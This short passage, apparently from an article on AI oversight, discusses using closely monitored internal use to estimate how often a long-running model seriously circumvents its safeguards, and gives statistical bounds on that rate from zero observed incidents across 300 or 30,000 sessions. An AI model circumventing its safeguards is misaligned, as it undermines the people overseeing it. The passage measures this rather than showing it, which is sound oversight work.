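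Internal use could help answer this question because the work is real and developers can monitor it closely. OpenAI reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access to the long-running model, but it did not say how many sessions that covered. If monitoring missed nothing, the true rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as 1% with 300 independent sessions, but would probably be below 1 in 10,000 with 30,000.
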